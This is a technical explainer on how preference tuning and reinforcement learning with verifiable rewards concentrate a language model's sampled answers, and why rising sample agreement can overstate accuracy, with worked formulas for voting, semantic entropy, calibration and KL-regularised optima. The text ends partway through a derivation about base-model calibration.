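# How preference tuning and reinforcement learning change what agreement between a language model's samples tells us

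## What sample agreement is and what it means for it to be informative

A large language model can give different answers to the same question. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Each answer produced this way is a sample. Sample agreement is the extent to which several samples for one question give the same answer. People use it to choose the most frequent answer and to judge how far to trust that answer. The second use needs more care because developers train almost every publicly used model well beyond text prediction, and this later training tends to concentrate the samples on fewer answers. Agreement can then rise without the answers getting any better.

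### Sampling, temperature and the vote

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token i in its vocabulary the model computes a score zᵢ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the user sets. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. As T grows, the options approach equal probability, and as T falls toward zero, all the probability moves to the top option. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes both limits for classifiers, and they also apply to tokens.

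Suppose three one-token answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.5, their probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so samples agree more often even though the model hasn't changed. A fair comparison of sample agreement across two models therefore has to use the same temperature for both.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used agreement between samples to choose an answer in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering, drew 40 samples at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, discarded the reasoning, and kept the most common final answer, which is the a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where aᵢ is the final answer of sample i. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4% with this method and 56.5% when it always took the most probable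 next token. Researchers call the method majority voting, but "plurality answer" is a more exact name for the result because the winner needs only a plurality.

The method rests on the hypothesis that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes lead to scattered answers. Wang and colleagues, who proposed this, found that the share of samples agreeing with the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. They suggested treating low agreement as a warning that the model may be wrong. That suggestion has lasted, but their experiments used off-the-shelf models without further tuning, so they don't show how tuning affects the correlation. The majority vote remains a standard baseline. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) applies it to 16 responses from each of three open reasoning models on competition mathematics.

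*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the answer with the highest total probability under the model, summed over all the lines of reasoning that end in it. The chance that the vote misses this answer shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, and it shrinks faster the further the top answer leads the runner-up. If that top answer is wrong, a vote over a thousand samples will return it more reliably than a vote over ten.

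### The stages of training

A base model comes from the first and largest stage of training, which maximises the probability of the actual next token across a vast body of text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Experimenters commonly put a few solved examples in the prompt so that the model continues with an answer, as Wang and colleagues did.

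Everything after the base model is post-training, and the textbook order has three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also maximises the probability of the next token, now on example responses to instructions.
2. Preference tuning raises the probability of responses that people or other models judge better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to such judgements and then train the language model to score highly on it; direct preference optimisation (DPO), as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses.
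3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) maximises how often the model's responses pass an automatic check, such as a match with the known answer to a mathematics problem. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and placed the stage after preference tuning.

Recent recipes depart from this order. According to Lambert, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a short round of SFT, a long run of RLVR, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, and a last round of reinforcement learning that mixed verifiable and preference rewards. The developers of several 2026 models go further and train separate specialist models, then merge their skills into one final model. To attribute a change in agreement to one stage, a researcher needs the versions saved between stages. Some open-weight projects publish these versions, but the developers of the most complex commercial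 models have not released full details of their training, so most of the evidence on agreement comes from open-weight models.

### Ten answers to one question

Suppose we sample a model ten times on the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and get "Canberra" three times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once, "Sydney" twice, "It's Sydney" once and "Melbourne" once. If we group the samples by meaning, we have six for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne.

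The vote share is the fraction of samples that give the plurality answer, here 6/10 = 0.6.

Semantic entropy also takes account of how the other samples divide. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it to stop differences of wording from passing for differences of opinion. With p(c) as the probability of meaning c, the definition is

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

and the example gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90. Over the six distinct strings, without grouping, the same formula gives 1.70, and nearly half of that is mere phrasing. If all ten samples mean the same, semantic entropy is zero; if all ten differ, it is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Two questions can share a vote share of 0.6 and still differ in entropy, since four stray samples with four different answers would raise the figure from 0.90 to 1.23.

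Measuring agreement requires deciding which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues used a second, smaller model that groups two answers when each implies the other. It was right more than 92% of the time on 300 pairs that they labelled by hand. Their original version weights each answer by the probability the language model gave it. The simple count used above is the discrete variant from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues drew ten samples per question at temperature 1 and found that the two versions perform about equally well.

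The single-cluster rate is the fraction of questions in a set for which every sample falls into one meaning group. The Australian question has three groups, so it is not counted as single-cluster. If all ten samples had said Canberra, it would have been, with a vote share of 1 and an entropy of 0. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) uses this rate as the main measure of lost diversity, partly because it can be computed without an answer key.

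The single-cluster rate depends heavily on the grouping method. On the same 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Liu found a rate of 40% when grouping answers by the letter pairs they share and 79% when comparing numerical representations of the text. The letter-pair method is stricter, but it can still merge answers that contradict each other. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" share about two thirds of their letter pairs, well above Liu's threshold of 0.4, so the method would group them together. A single-cluster rate is therefore not very informative on its own. The difference between two models under one grouping method is more informative, provided the models phrase their answers in similar ways.

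Two further measures bring in correctness. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary single-sample accuracy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then average over questions. For the Australian question n = 10 and c = 6, so pass@1 is 0.6 and pass@3 is 1 − 4/120 ≈ 0.97.

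Maj@k is the accuracy of the plurality answer among k samples. Unlike pass@k, it gives no credit for a correct answer that is outvoted. If Melbourne were the capital, pass@10 would still be 1 because one sample had found it, but maj@10 would be 0 because Canberra was the most common answer. This is why the two measures diverge as k grows. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which presented Google's Minerva models, pass@k kept improving with more samples, but voting on GSM8K had reached 97% of its final accuracy by 16 samples.

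### Calibration and discrimination

To call agreement informative is to make one of two claims about it. The first is calibration: the vote share matches the frequency of correct answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, put it in terms of questions with 70% agreement, of which the plurality answer should be right on 70%. (They find that base models often come close to this and that tuned models often do not.) The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error. Guo and colleagues sort n questions into bins Bₘ by confidence and compute

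ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where acc is the accuracy in a bin, conf is the average confidence there, and zero is perfect. The result depends on how many bins the researcher chooses and where they begin and end, a weakness that *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) points out, so ECE figures from papers with different bins are only roughly comparable.

The second claim, discrimination, is that a model's samples agree more on questions it gets right than on questions it gets wrong. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Farquhar and colleagues explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 across their 30 combinations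 of model and task.

Calibration and discrimination don't imply each other. A model with a vote share of 0.6 on every question and an accuracy of 60% has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Which property matters depends on the use. A clinic that wants to pass the most doubtful tenth of its questions to a doctor needs only discrimination, because it only has to rank the questions. Anyone who reads "nine samples out of ten" as a 90% chance of being right needs calibration.

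### The same questions before and after tuning

The two can diverge, as in the invented figures below. Each of ten questions gets ten samples. Tuning doesn't change the plurality answer to any question, so six are right and four are wrong both before and after. The ECE uses a separate bin for each possible vote share.

| Questions | Plurality answer | Before tuning | After: order kept | After: right answers gain most | After: wrong answers gain most |
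|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | right | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | wrong | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | right | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| **Mean vote share** | | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Plurality accuracy** | | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **ECE** | | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Before tuning, the model is perfectly calibrated because it is right on four of the five questions with a vote share of 0.8 and on two of the five with a vote share of 0.4. After tuning, it is miscalibrated in every column. The mean vote share is now 0.9 and the accuracy is 0.6. The ECE is an average of absolute gaps between vote share and accuracy, so it can't be smaller than the 0.3 gap between their averages, regardless of which questions the model gets right.

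Discrimination depends on which questions gained agreement. In the "order kept" column the ranking is unchanged, and a developer who knew the answers to some similar questions could correct the scores by reading 1.0 as 0.8 and 0.8 as 0.4. Where right answers gained most, agreement now separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its face value has become misleading. In the last column, a user who trusts the unanimous answers trusts three wrong ones. If every question came back unanimous, every vote share would be 1, every semantic entropy would be 0 and the AUROC would be 0.5, and no relabelling of the scores could restore the ranking. Liu makes this point about single-cluster questions.

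Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, describe the favourable arrangement, in which correct answers gather in one group and incorrect ones scatter. Their measurements also show that the two properties can change separately. They trained a Llama model with RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and tested it on that set and three others. On average, the ECE worsened slightly, from 0.173 to 0.186, while the AUROC improved from 0.747 to 0.767. Both measures improved on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose from 19% to 31%, but both worsened on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries outside the training data, where accuracy stayed at 45%. These results are not fully comparable with the invented table, because the starting model may not have been a base model and the confidence was exp(−SE), which for the Australian question would be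 0.41, while the vote share is 0.6.

The table also shows why accuracy here has to mean the accuracy of the plurality answer. If we assume for simplicity that the four questions with wrong pluralities never yield a correct sample, pass@1 rises from 0.40 to 0.56 in the "order kept" column, but the vote gets the same number of questions right.

When post-training raises agreement in a model that starts out calibrated, the rise in mean vote share is justified only up to the rise in plurality accuracy, and any further increase is overconfidence. Measured gains in plurality accuracy can be small. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the maj@32 of a small Qwen model from 48.8% to 50.2%, averaged over six benchmarks. A gain of that size would justify an increase of 1.4 percentage points in mean vote share. In the invented table,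 mean vote share rises by 30 points with no gain in accuracy to justify it.

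## Why training for reward concentrates answers

In the invented table, the rise in vote share after tuning was an assumption, but real training tends to raise it too. This is because preference tuning and RLVR both train the model to maximise a reward, a numerical score for each response. A small difference in reward between two answers can become a large difference in how often the model gives them.

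### Reward with a penalty for change

If developers maximised the reward alone, the best possible model would always give the single highest-scoring response, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For one question, let p(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, q(y) its probability after training, and r(y) its reward. Training then maximises

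J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

The maximum has a simple form. Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

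J(q) = −β Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / [p(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The terms in square brackets don't add up to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

p*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q ‖ p*)

Only the last term depends on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is q = p*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof. Under p*, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). DPO has the same optimum.

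Suppose a model gives three answers with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and one answer earns 0.1 more reward than the other two. Suppose also that all responses with the same answer earn the same reward, so the formula applies to answers as well as to responses.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| First earns 0.1 more, β = 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
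| Second earns 0.1 more, β = 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| First earns 0.1 more, β = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Second earns 0.1 more, β = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

At β = 0.05, the edge multiplies an answer's odds against each rival by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. If the first answer has the edge, its share rises from 0.50 to 0.88, but it was already the plurality answer, so a vote is as accurate as before. If the second answer has the edge, it becomes the plurality answer with a share of 0.76. The second answer overtakes the first whenever its edge exceeds β ln(0.5/0.3), which is 0.026 at β = 0.05 and 0.26 at β = 0.5.

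The title of the 2022 paper suggests a way to judge whether such a rise in share is justified. In Bayesian terms, the old shares are the prior and exp(r/β) is the weight of new evidence. If the evidence really favoured the first answer by 7.4 to 1, it would be right to raise a prior of 0.5 to 0.88. But the same reward difference counts as 7.4 to 1 at β = 0.05 and only 1.2 to 1 at β = 0.5. Developers choose β to keep training stable while the reward rises, not to match how strongly a reward difference indicates correctness.

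### How a taste for familiar text becomes sharpening

The judges whose preferences set the reward in preference tuning have tastes that are separate from correctness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators favour familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research in which people like what they have met before and take text that is easy to read to be truer. As a measure of familiarity they use the log-probability of the response under the starting model, so the reward becomes

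r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p(y)

where r_true is the real usefulness of the response and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which depends only on the question and cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum turns the second term into a power of p:

p*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

The exponent is greater than one whenever α is positive. The last factor is constant among equally useful responses, so tuning only sharpens the distribution over them, raising the old probabilities to that exponent and rescaling them to add up to one. An exponent of 2 turns shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, the same as sampling whole responses at a temperature of one half.

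Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the response that was more probable under a base model usually got the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted α was 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with that of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 supplied the judgements for one of these datasets, so the bias isn't confined to human annotators.

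These results are better evidence for the sign of α than for the size of the exponent. The regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula needs the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total, which gives an exponent of 1.11 at β = 0.05. Using 0.57 in the formula without this correction would give 12.4. For a five-token answer, the corrected exponent would be 3.3 if the estimate held for answers that short, so the same bias could sharpen short answers much more than long ones. Pairs with equal correctness can also differ in clarity or organisation, so if clearer text also tends to be more probable, part of the measured α is a preference for real quality.

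*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more judgements would not remove the bias, because a reward model that fits the judgements perfectly also fits the preference for typical text. The paper contrasts preference tuning with SFT, which in its experiments had no built-in tendency to narrow a model's outputs. Some models were less diverse than the text they were trained to imitate and others were more diverse, depending on the model and the dataset. This is evidence against the idea that any further training is enough to concentrate answers.

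### When sharpening changes the plurality answer

Raising the probabilities of responses to a power greater than one never changes the order of individual responses, but it can change which answer wins a vote, because a vote adds up all the responses that share an answer. Suppose the correct answer has a total probability of 0.6, spread evenly over six phrasings, and a wrong answer has 0.4 on a single phrasing. The correct answer wins the vote. Squaring the probabilities gives the correct answer 6 × 0.1² = 0.06 and the wrong one 0.4² = 0.16. After rescaling, the wrong answer has a share of 0.73.

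In this example, the switch happens at any exponent above ln 6 / ln 4, or about 1.29. The wrong answer wins because all its probability is in one place, not because the reward favors wrong answers.

This matters most where a response includes its reasoning, since each different line of reasoning is a different response. Wang and colleagues argued for majority voting on the grounds that many lines of reasoning lead to a correct answer. Sharpening whole responses penalises that kind of answer, because each line of reasoning that reaches it has only a little of the probability. Sharpening can also favour the correct answer, if the mistakes are varied and one standard derivation leads to the right answer.

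### Concentration with an accurate reward

Answers can concentrate even when annotators have no bias and the reward model makes no errors. RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). If 60% of annotators prefer A, an accurate reward model scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Tuning to the optimum multiplies A's odds against B by 1.5^(1/β). If A and B were equally likely before tuning, the tuned model gives A 60% of the time at β = 1, 98% of the time at β = 0.1, and 99.97% of the time at β = 0.05.

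Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, credit Xiao and colleagues (2024) with identifying this problem, under the name of preference collapse. A modest majority among annotators becomes near-unanimity among samples. Xiao and colleagues' remedy adds a bonus for entropy, which rewards spread-out outputs. For example, if an entropy bonus of weight one replaces the KL penalty, the optimum is proportional to exp(r), which gives A and B shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the annotators' split. Even then, an answer's vote share on a factual question would measure how many annotators favoured it, not the chance that it is correct.

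GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) extend the argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They treat training as an attempt to match a target distribution defined by the reward, the starting model and the penalty, and they show that common settings make the target itself concentrated. A weak penalty concentrates the target by magnifying differences in reward, as in the 60–40 example. The target can also inherit concentration from the starting model. When two responses have equal rewards, exp(r/β) is the same for both, so a response that was 99 times rarer than the other stays 99 times rarer. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a better training algorithm can't solve the problem, because even a perfect one would reproduce this target.

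*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning for reasoning to the usual penalty, KL(q ‖ p). This is the "reverse" form of the divergence, and a common textbook intuition is that minimising it makes a model settle on one peak of its target. But GX-Chen and colleagues find concentrated targets under both reverse and forward KL penalties. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to concentrate to the average reward, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing that pressure. The formula for p* supports this view, at least for a model flexible enough to reach the optimum, because raising β always moves the answer shares back toward their starting values.

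### Right-or-wrong rewards

In RLVR the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states that, without an added entropy term, any optimal model puts all its probability on one complete, correct response. If that were true, collapse would follow from the objective alone.

Ma and colleagues argue that the average reward is a linear function of the probabilities, so it reaches its maximum over all possible distributions at a corner, where one response has probability 1. This is true, but other distributions can reach the same maximum. If two responses are correct, a model that gives each half the time earns an average reward of 1, as does a model that always gives the first. In the detailed proof in their appendix, they concede that every distribution over correct responses is equally good. The proposition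 therefore holds only for optima at corners, and nothing in the objective leads training to a corner.

Among policies that earn the same reward, a KL penalty, however small, favours diversity. Dymetman proves that as the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the starting model with its wrong responses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. In his example, three correct responses have probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones have 0.25 each. In the limit, the correct responses have probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, in the same proportions as before.

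Dymetman doubts that real training reaches that ideal distribution, because a neural network usually can't represent it exactly and can only approximate it. He compares two approximations. One is correct 93% of the time and nearly keeps the old proportions among correct responses. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives one response 88% of the time. Working out the objective for both shows that the second scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064. When the penalty is this weak, five extra points of accuracy outweigh almost any loss of variety. The textbook intuition about reverse KL partly applies here, since it concerns models that can't match their target. Many RLVR runs, including the one by Ma and colleagues, set β to zero, so their objective has no tie-breaker between equally accurate models.

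### How finite sampling removes correct responses

If the objective doesn't favour any correct response over another, the training process determines which ones become more likely. The dominant RLVR algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, it samples K responses and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. All correct responses in a group have the same advantage.

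Equal advantages still lead to unequal treatment, as Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show. Suppose a model has three correct responses, each with probability 1/3, and draws six samples. Each response appears exactly twice in only 12% of such groups. In the rest, at least one appears more often than another and gets a larger total update, since every appearance adds to it. It is then more likely to appear in the next group. For two correct responses with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change at each step is

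E[Δ ln(π₁/π₂)] = η A K (π₁ − π₂)

where A is the shared advantage and η is the effective learning rate. The larger response pulls ahead, and it does so faster as the gap widens.

Rare correct responses then become even rarer. With groups of eight, a response with a probability of 0.01 is missing from 92% of groups. When it is missing, its score stays the same while the scores of other correct responses rise, so its probability falls. Lochab and colleagues confirmed the whole sequence in a small simulation with three correct responses, where they could track every probability exactly. GRPO concentrated on whichever correct response started with the highest probability. When all three started with equal probability, it concentrated on an arbitrary one.

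Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar reach a similar end by a different route. In their analysis GRPO keeps the proportions among correct responses unchanged on average, and the only thing that moves them is the randomness of each batch. The proportions wander until one response, or a small set, holds nearly everything. Biologists know this process as genetic drift, and in its simplest form a response's chance of being the survivor equals its initial share of the correct probability. The two accounts differ because they model the update differently. Lochab and colleagues use ordinary gradient steps, in which a response's score rises in proportion to its probability. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a mathematical flow in which all correct responses grow at the same relative rate. A real language model matches neither exactly, because its responses share parameters and a change to one affects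 many others. (For DPO, the same flow pulls the preferred responses toward equal probability, although batch noise can still let a few of them dominate.)

Drift among the correct responses slows sharply once a model solves a question almost every time. If all the responses in a group are correct, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *DSDR* (2026) notes that reward-only training learns only from groups that mix successes and failures. When a model solves a question 99% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight are all correct and provide no training signal. A model that gets a question wrong 99% of the time also gets no signal from 92% of its groups, so RLVR is slow to correct the errors on which samples agree most.

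Losing some of the ways to reach a correct answer does no direct harm to voting on the questions used in training. A typical mathematics problem has one right answer, so every correct response counts as a vote for it, whether the model keeps one line of reasoning or twenty. That answer's vote share rises because the model is right more often, so the rise is justified on that question.

On new questions, however, training may make samples agree on a wrong answer. Ma and colleagues argue that a model's scores vary continuously with its input, so extreme certainty on a training question extends to similar questions, where the correct answer may be different. Continuity does guarantee that this certainty extends some distance around each training question, but not how far, or whether it reaches questions that people actually ask. The loss of variety could have the same effect. If training has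 left a model with only one approach to a type of problem, its samples on a new problem of that type will tend to repeat the same mistake, whereas the starting model's mistakes would have varied. Neither argument establishes how often this happens, so it has to be measured.

### Inflation, saturation and promotion

These mechanisms damage the vote share in three ways, and the prospects for repair differ.

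The mildest change is inflation, in which shares rise but keep their order. With two possible answers, squaring the probabilities turns a share of 0.6 into 0.69 and a share of 0.8 into 0.94. Relabelling can undo this, as in the "order kept" column of the invented table. With more than two answers, sharpening can change the order of questions without changing the most common answer to any of them. If a question is split 0.55 to 0.45, squaring raises the top share to 0.60. If the top answer to another question has 0.45 and eleven others have 0.05 each, squaring raises the top share to 0.88, so the second question overtakes the first. The vote share alone is then not enough to reverse the change, but someone who knew the exponent and all the shares could still do so.

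Saturation happens when the shares for different questions are so close to one that we can't distinguish them with a practical number of samples. Ten samples are unanimous 35% of the time if the model's true share for an answer is 0.90, and 90% of the time if it is 0.99. Relabelling can't separate questions whose samples are all unanimous, but drawing more samples can. A hundred samples are still unanimous 37% of the time at a share of 0.99, but almost never at 0.90. The number of samples needed grows quickly as the share approaches one. At 0.999, it takes a thousand samples on average to see a single different answer.

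Small samples also inflate the vote share of the most common answer. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, prove that the observed share is biased upward unless the model always gives the same answer, because chance helps decide which answer wins. For a model evenly split between two answers, the winning share over ten samples averages 0.62 instead of 0.5. The fraction of sample pairs that agree is an unbiased estimate of the chance that two fresh samples match, so it is a fairer basis for comparing models when samples are few.

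Promotion is the most serious, because a wrong answer becomes the plurality answer. In the example with β = 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.1 raised the second answer's share from 0.30 to 0.76. If the first answer was correct, the vote is now wrong, and by a wider margin than it was right before tuning. Rescaling the shares can lower the stated confidence but can't make the first answer the plurality again. If tuning has also raised correct answers to 0.76 on other questions, rescaling assigns the same confidence to the correct and incorrect answers.

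Preference tuning can directly make a wrong answer more likely by rewarding it when annotators prefer it. RLVR with a reliable checker gives wrong answers no reward, so it tends to make them less likely on its training questions. RLVR can make a wrong answer more likely only if the checker is faulty or if training on some questions changes the answers to others.

### How spread out the errors must be

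High agreement can guarantee a correct answer under one condition, which Khanbayov and Kurban state precisely. Let c be the probability of the correct answer and w the probability of the most common wrong answer. Define the spread of the errors as

L = (1 − c) / w

L is 1 if all the wrong samples agree with each other, and 3 if they divide evenly among three wrong answers. If the plurality answer is wrong, its share is w, which equals (1 − c)/L and so can't be more than 1/L. Any answer with a share above 1/L must therefore be correct. With errors spread evenly over three answers, a share just above one third is enough. If L is 1, the threshold is 1, so even a unanimous answer can be wrong.

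Khanbayov and Kurban measured L for three open-weight models that answer questions about charts. They drew the same data in eight styles and compared each model's answers across the versions, so the variation came from chart style rather than repeated sampling. On questions where the plurality answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. This means the most common wrong answer typically made up two thirds to three quarters of all wrong responses. The thresholds for L values of 1.33 and 1.50 are 0.75 and 0.67, respectively.

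These medians don't provide a guarantee, because half of the wrongly answered questions have a lower L and require a higher threshold. A guarantee would have to use the lowest L of any question in the set. Measuring L also requires an answer key, so the threshold has to be set on questions with known answers. Applying it to other questions assumes that their errors are at least as spread out.

Sharpening undermines that assumption because it concentrates the wrong answers along with the right ones. If the correct answer has a share of 0.5 and two wrong answers have shares of 0.3 and 0.2, L is 1.67 and the threshold is 0.60. Squaring the probabilities and renormalizing them raises the correct answer's share to 0.66, which is above the old threshold. But it also lowers L to 1.44, which raises the threshold to 0.69, so the correct answer's share is still below it. A threshold measured before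 tuning is therefore too low for the tuned model.

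## Why a base model's vote shares can match its accuracy

Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple found that when base models answer directly, without reasoning first, their vote shares usually come close to their accuracy. This isn't an obvious result of next-token training, which scores one token at a time, while a vote adds up whole responses that may have no words in common. The researchers also proposed an explanation that predicts when the match should fail.

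### Sorting responses into answers

The explanation starts with a function B that takes a question x and a response z and returns an answer class. For the Australian question, B puts "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" in one class. The model's probability for class k is the total probability of the responses in it:

π(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all z with B(x, z) = k

Let k* be the class with the largest total and s = π(k*) its share. As the number of samples grows, the vote share settles at s. The model is calibrated under B if, for every value of s that occurs,

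P( B(x, y) = k* | s ) = s

where y is the reference response to question x. When B groups responses by meaning, this is the calibration defined earlier.

B can be any rule for sorting responses. For example, we could sort them by their first letter, and a model might be calibrated under that rule but not under one that sorts by meaning. Sorting by meaning played no part in training, so we need to explain why a model would be calibrated under it.

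### A wrong vote share as an avoidable loss

Next-token training minimises the log loss, the average of −ln p(y | x) over the training text. Suppose that on some group of questions the top class has a share of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. A simple correction could then lower the model's loss. Whenever the top share is 0.7, the correction multiplies the probability of every response in the top class by the same factor e^τ, then rescales so the probabilities add up to one.

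If the reference response is in the top class, the multiplication changes the loss by −τ. The rescaling adds ln(0.7e^τ + 0.3) on every question. The average change is therefore

ΔL(τ) = ln(0.7e^τ + 0.3) − 0.6τ

At τ = 0 the slope of this function is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, the gap between share and accuracy, so a small negative τ lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at τ ≈ −0.44, where the top share is 0.6 and the loss is about 0.023 per question lower than at τ = 0. Once the share equals the accuracy, the slope is zero and no correction of this kind lowers the loss.

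Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for any model, any sorting rule and any set of questions. Their corrections can use a different τ between −1 and 1 for each value of the top share, but must treat all responses in the top class alike. A model is perfectly calibrated under B if and only if no such correction lowers its average loss. The proof works in both directions because the loss is convex in τ, so a point with zero slope is a minimum.

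The idea has older roots. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) used the same exponential re-weighting to correct one chosen statistic of a language model's text while also improving the model. For classifiers with two classes, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) showed that the possible gain from simple post-processing bounds the calibration error from above and below. Nakkiran and colleagues extend these bounds to many classes. For the log loss, their result implies

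ECE ≤ √(G/2)

where G is the most that such corrections could reduce the loss, with τ now allowed to range from −4 to 4, and the ECE is the version without bins. In the example G is 0.023, which gives a bound of 0.106, just above the true error of 0.1.

The same formula guarantees an error below 0.02 only if the possible gain is under 0.0008 per question. Removing an error that small would yield little gain in training, so the argument supports only approximate calibration.

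It also supports calibration only for the top share. Semantic entropy depends on the shares of all the answers, and these would all match real frequencies only if no correction that adjusts each class separately could lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues think there are too many such corrections for a model to learn them all. A base model's top share could therefore match its accuracy while its semantic entropy is inaccurate.

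### What the model must predict before it writes

The theorem doesn't say that real models are calibrated. For that, the explanation needs two more steps, and neither has a full proof.

Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining has already made any correction that would lower the loss and that the model could easily learn. They cite a related theorem about networks trained to the lowest possible loss for their size. If a small network can represent a set of corrections, none of those corrections will improve a slightly larger network trained this way. Language models don't reach the lowest possible loss, so the theorem makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

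The remaining step concerns which corrections are easy to learn. The correction applies to whole responses, but a model writes one token at a time, so it has to spread the change over its next-token probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues derive how. For each candidate token t,

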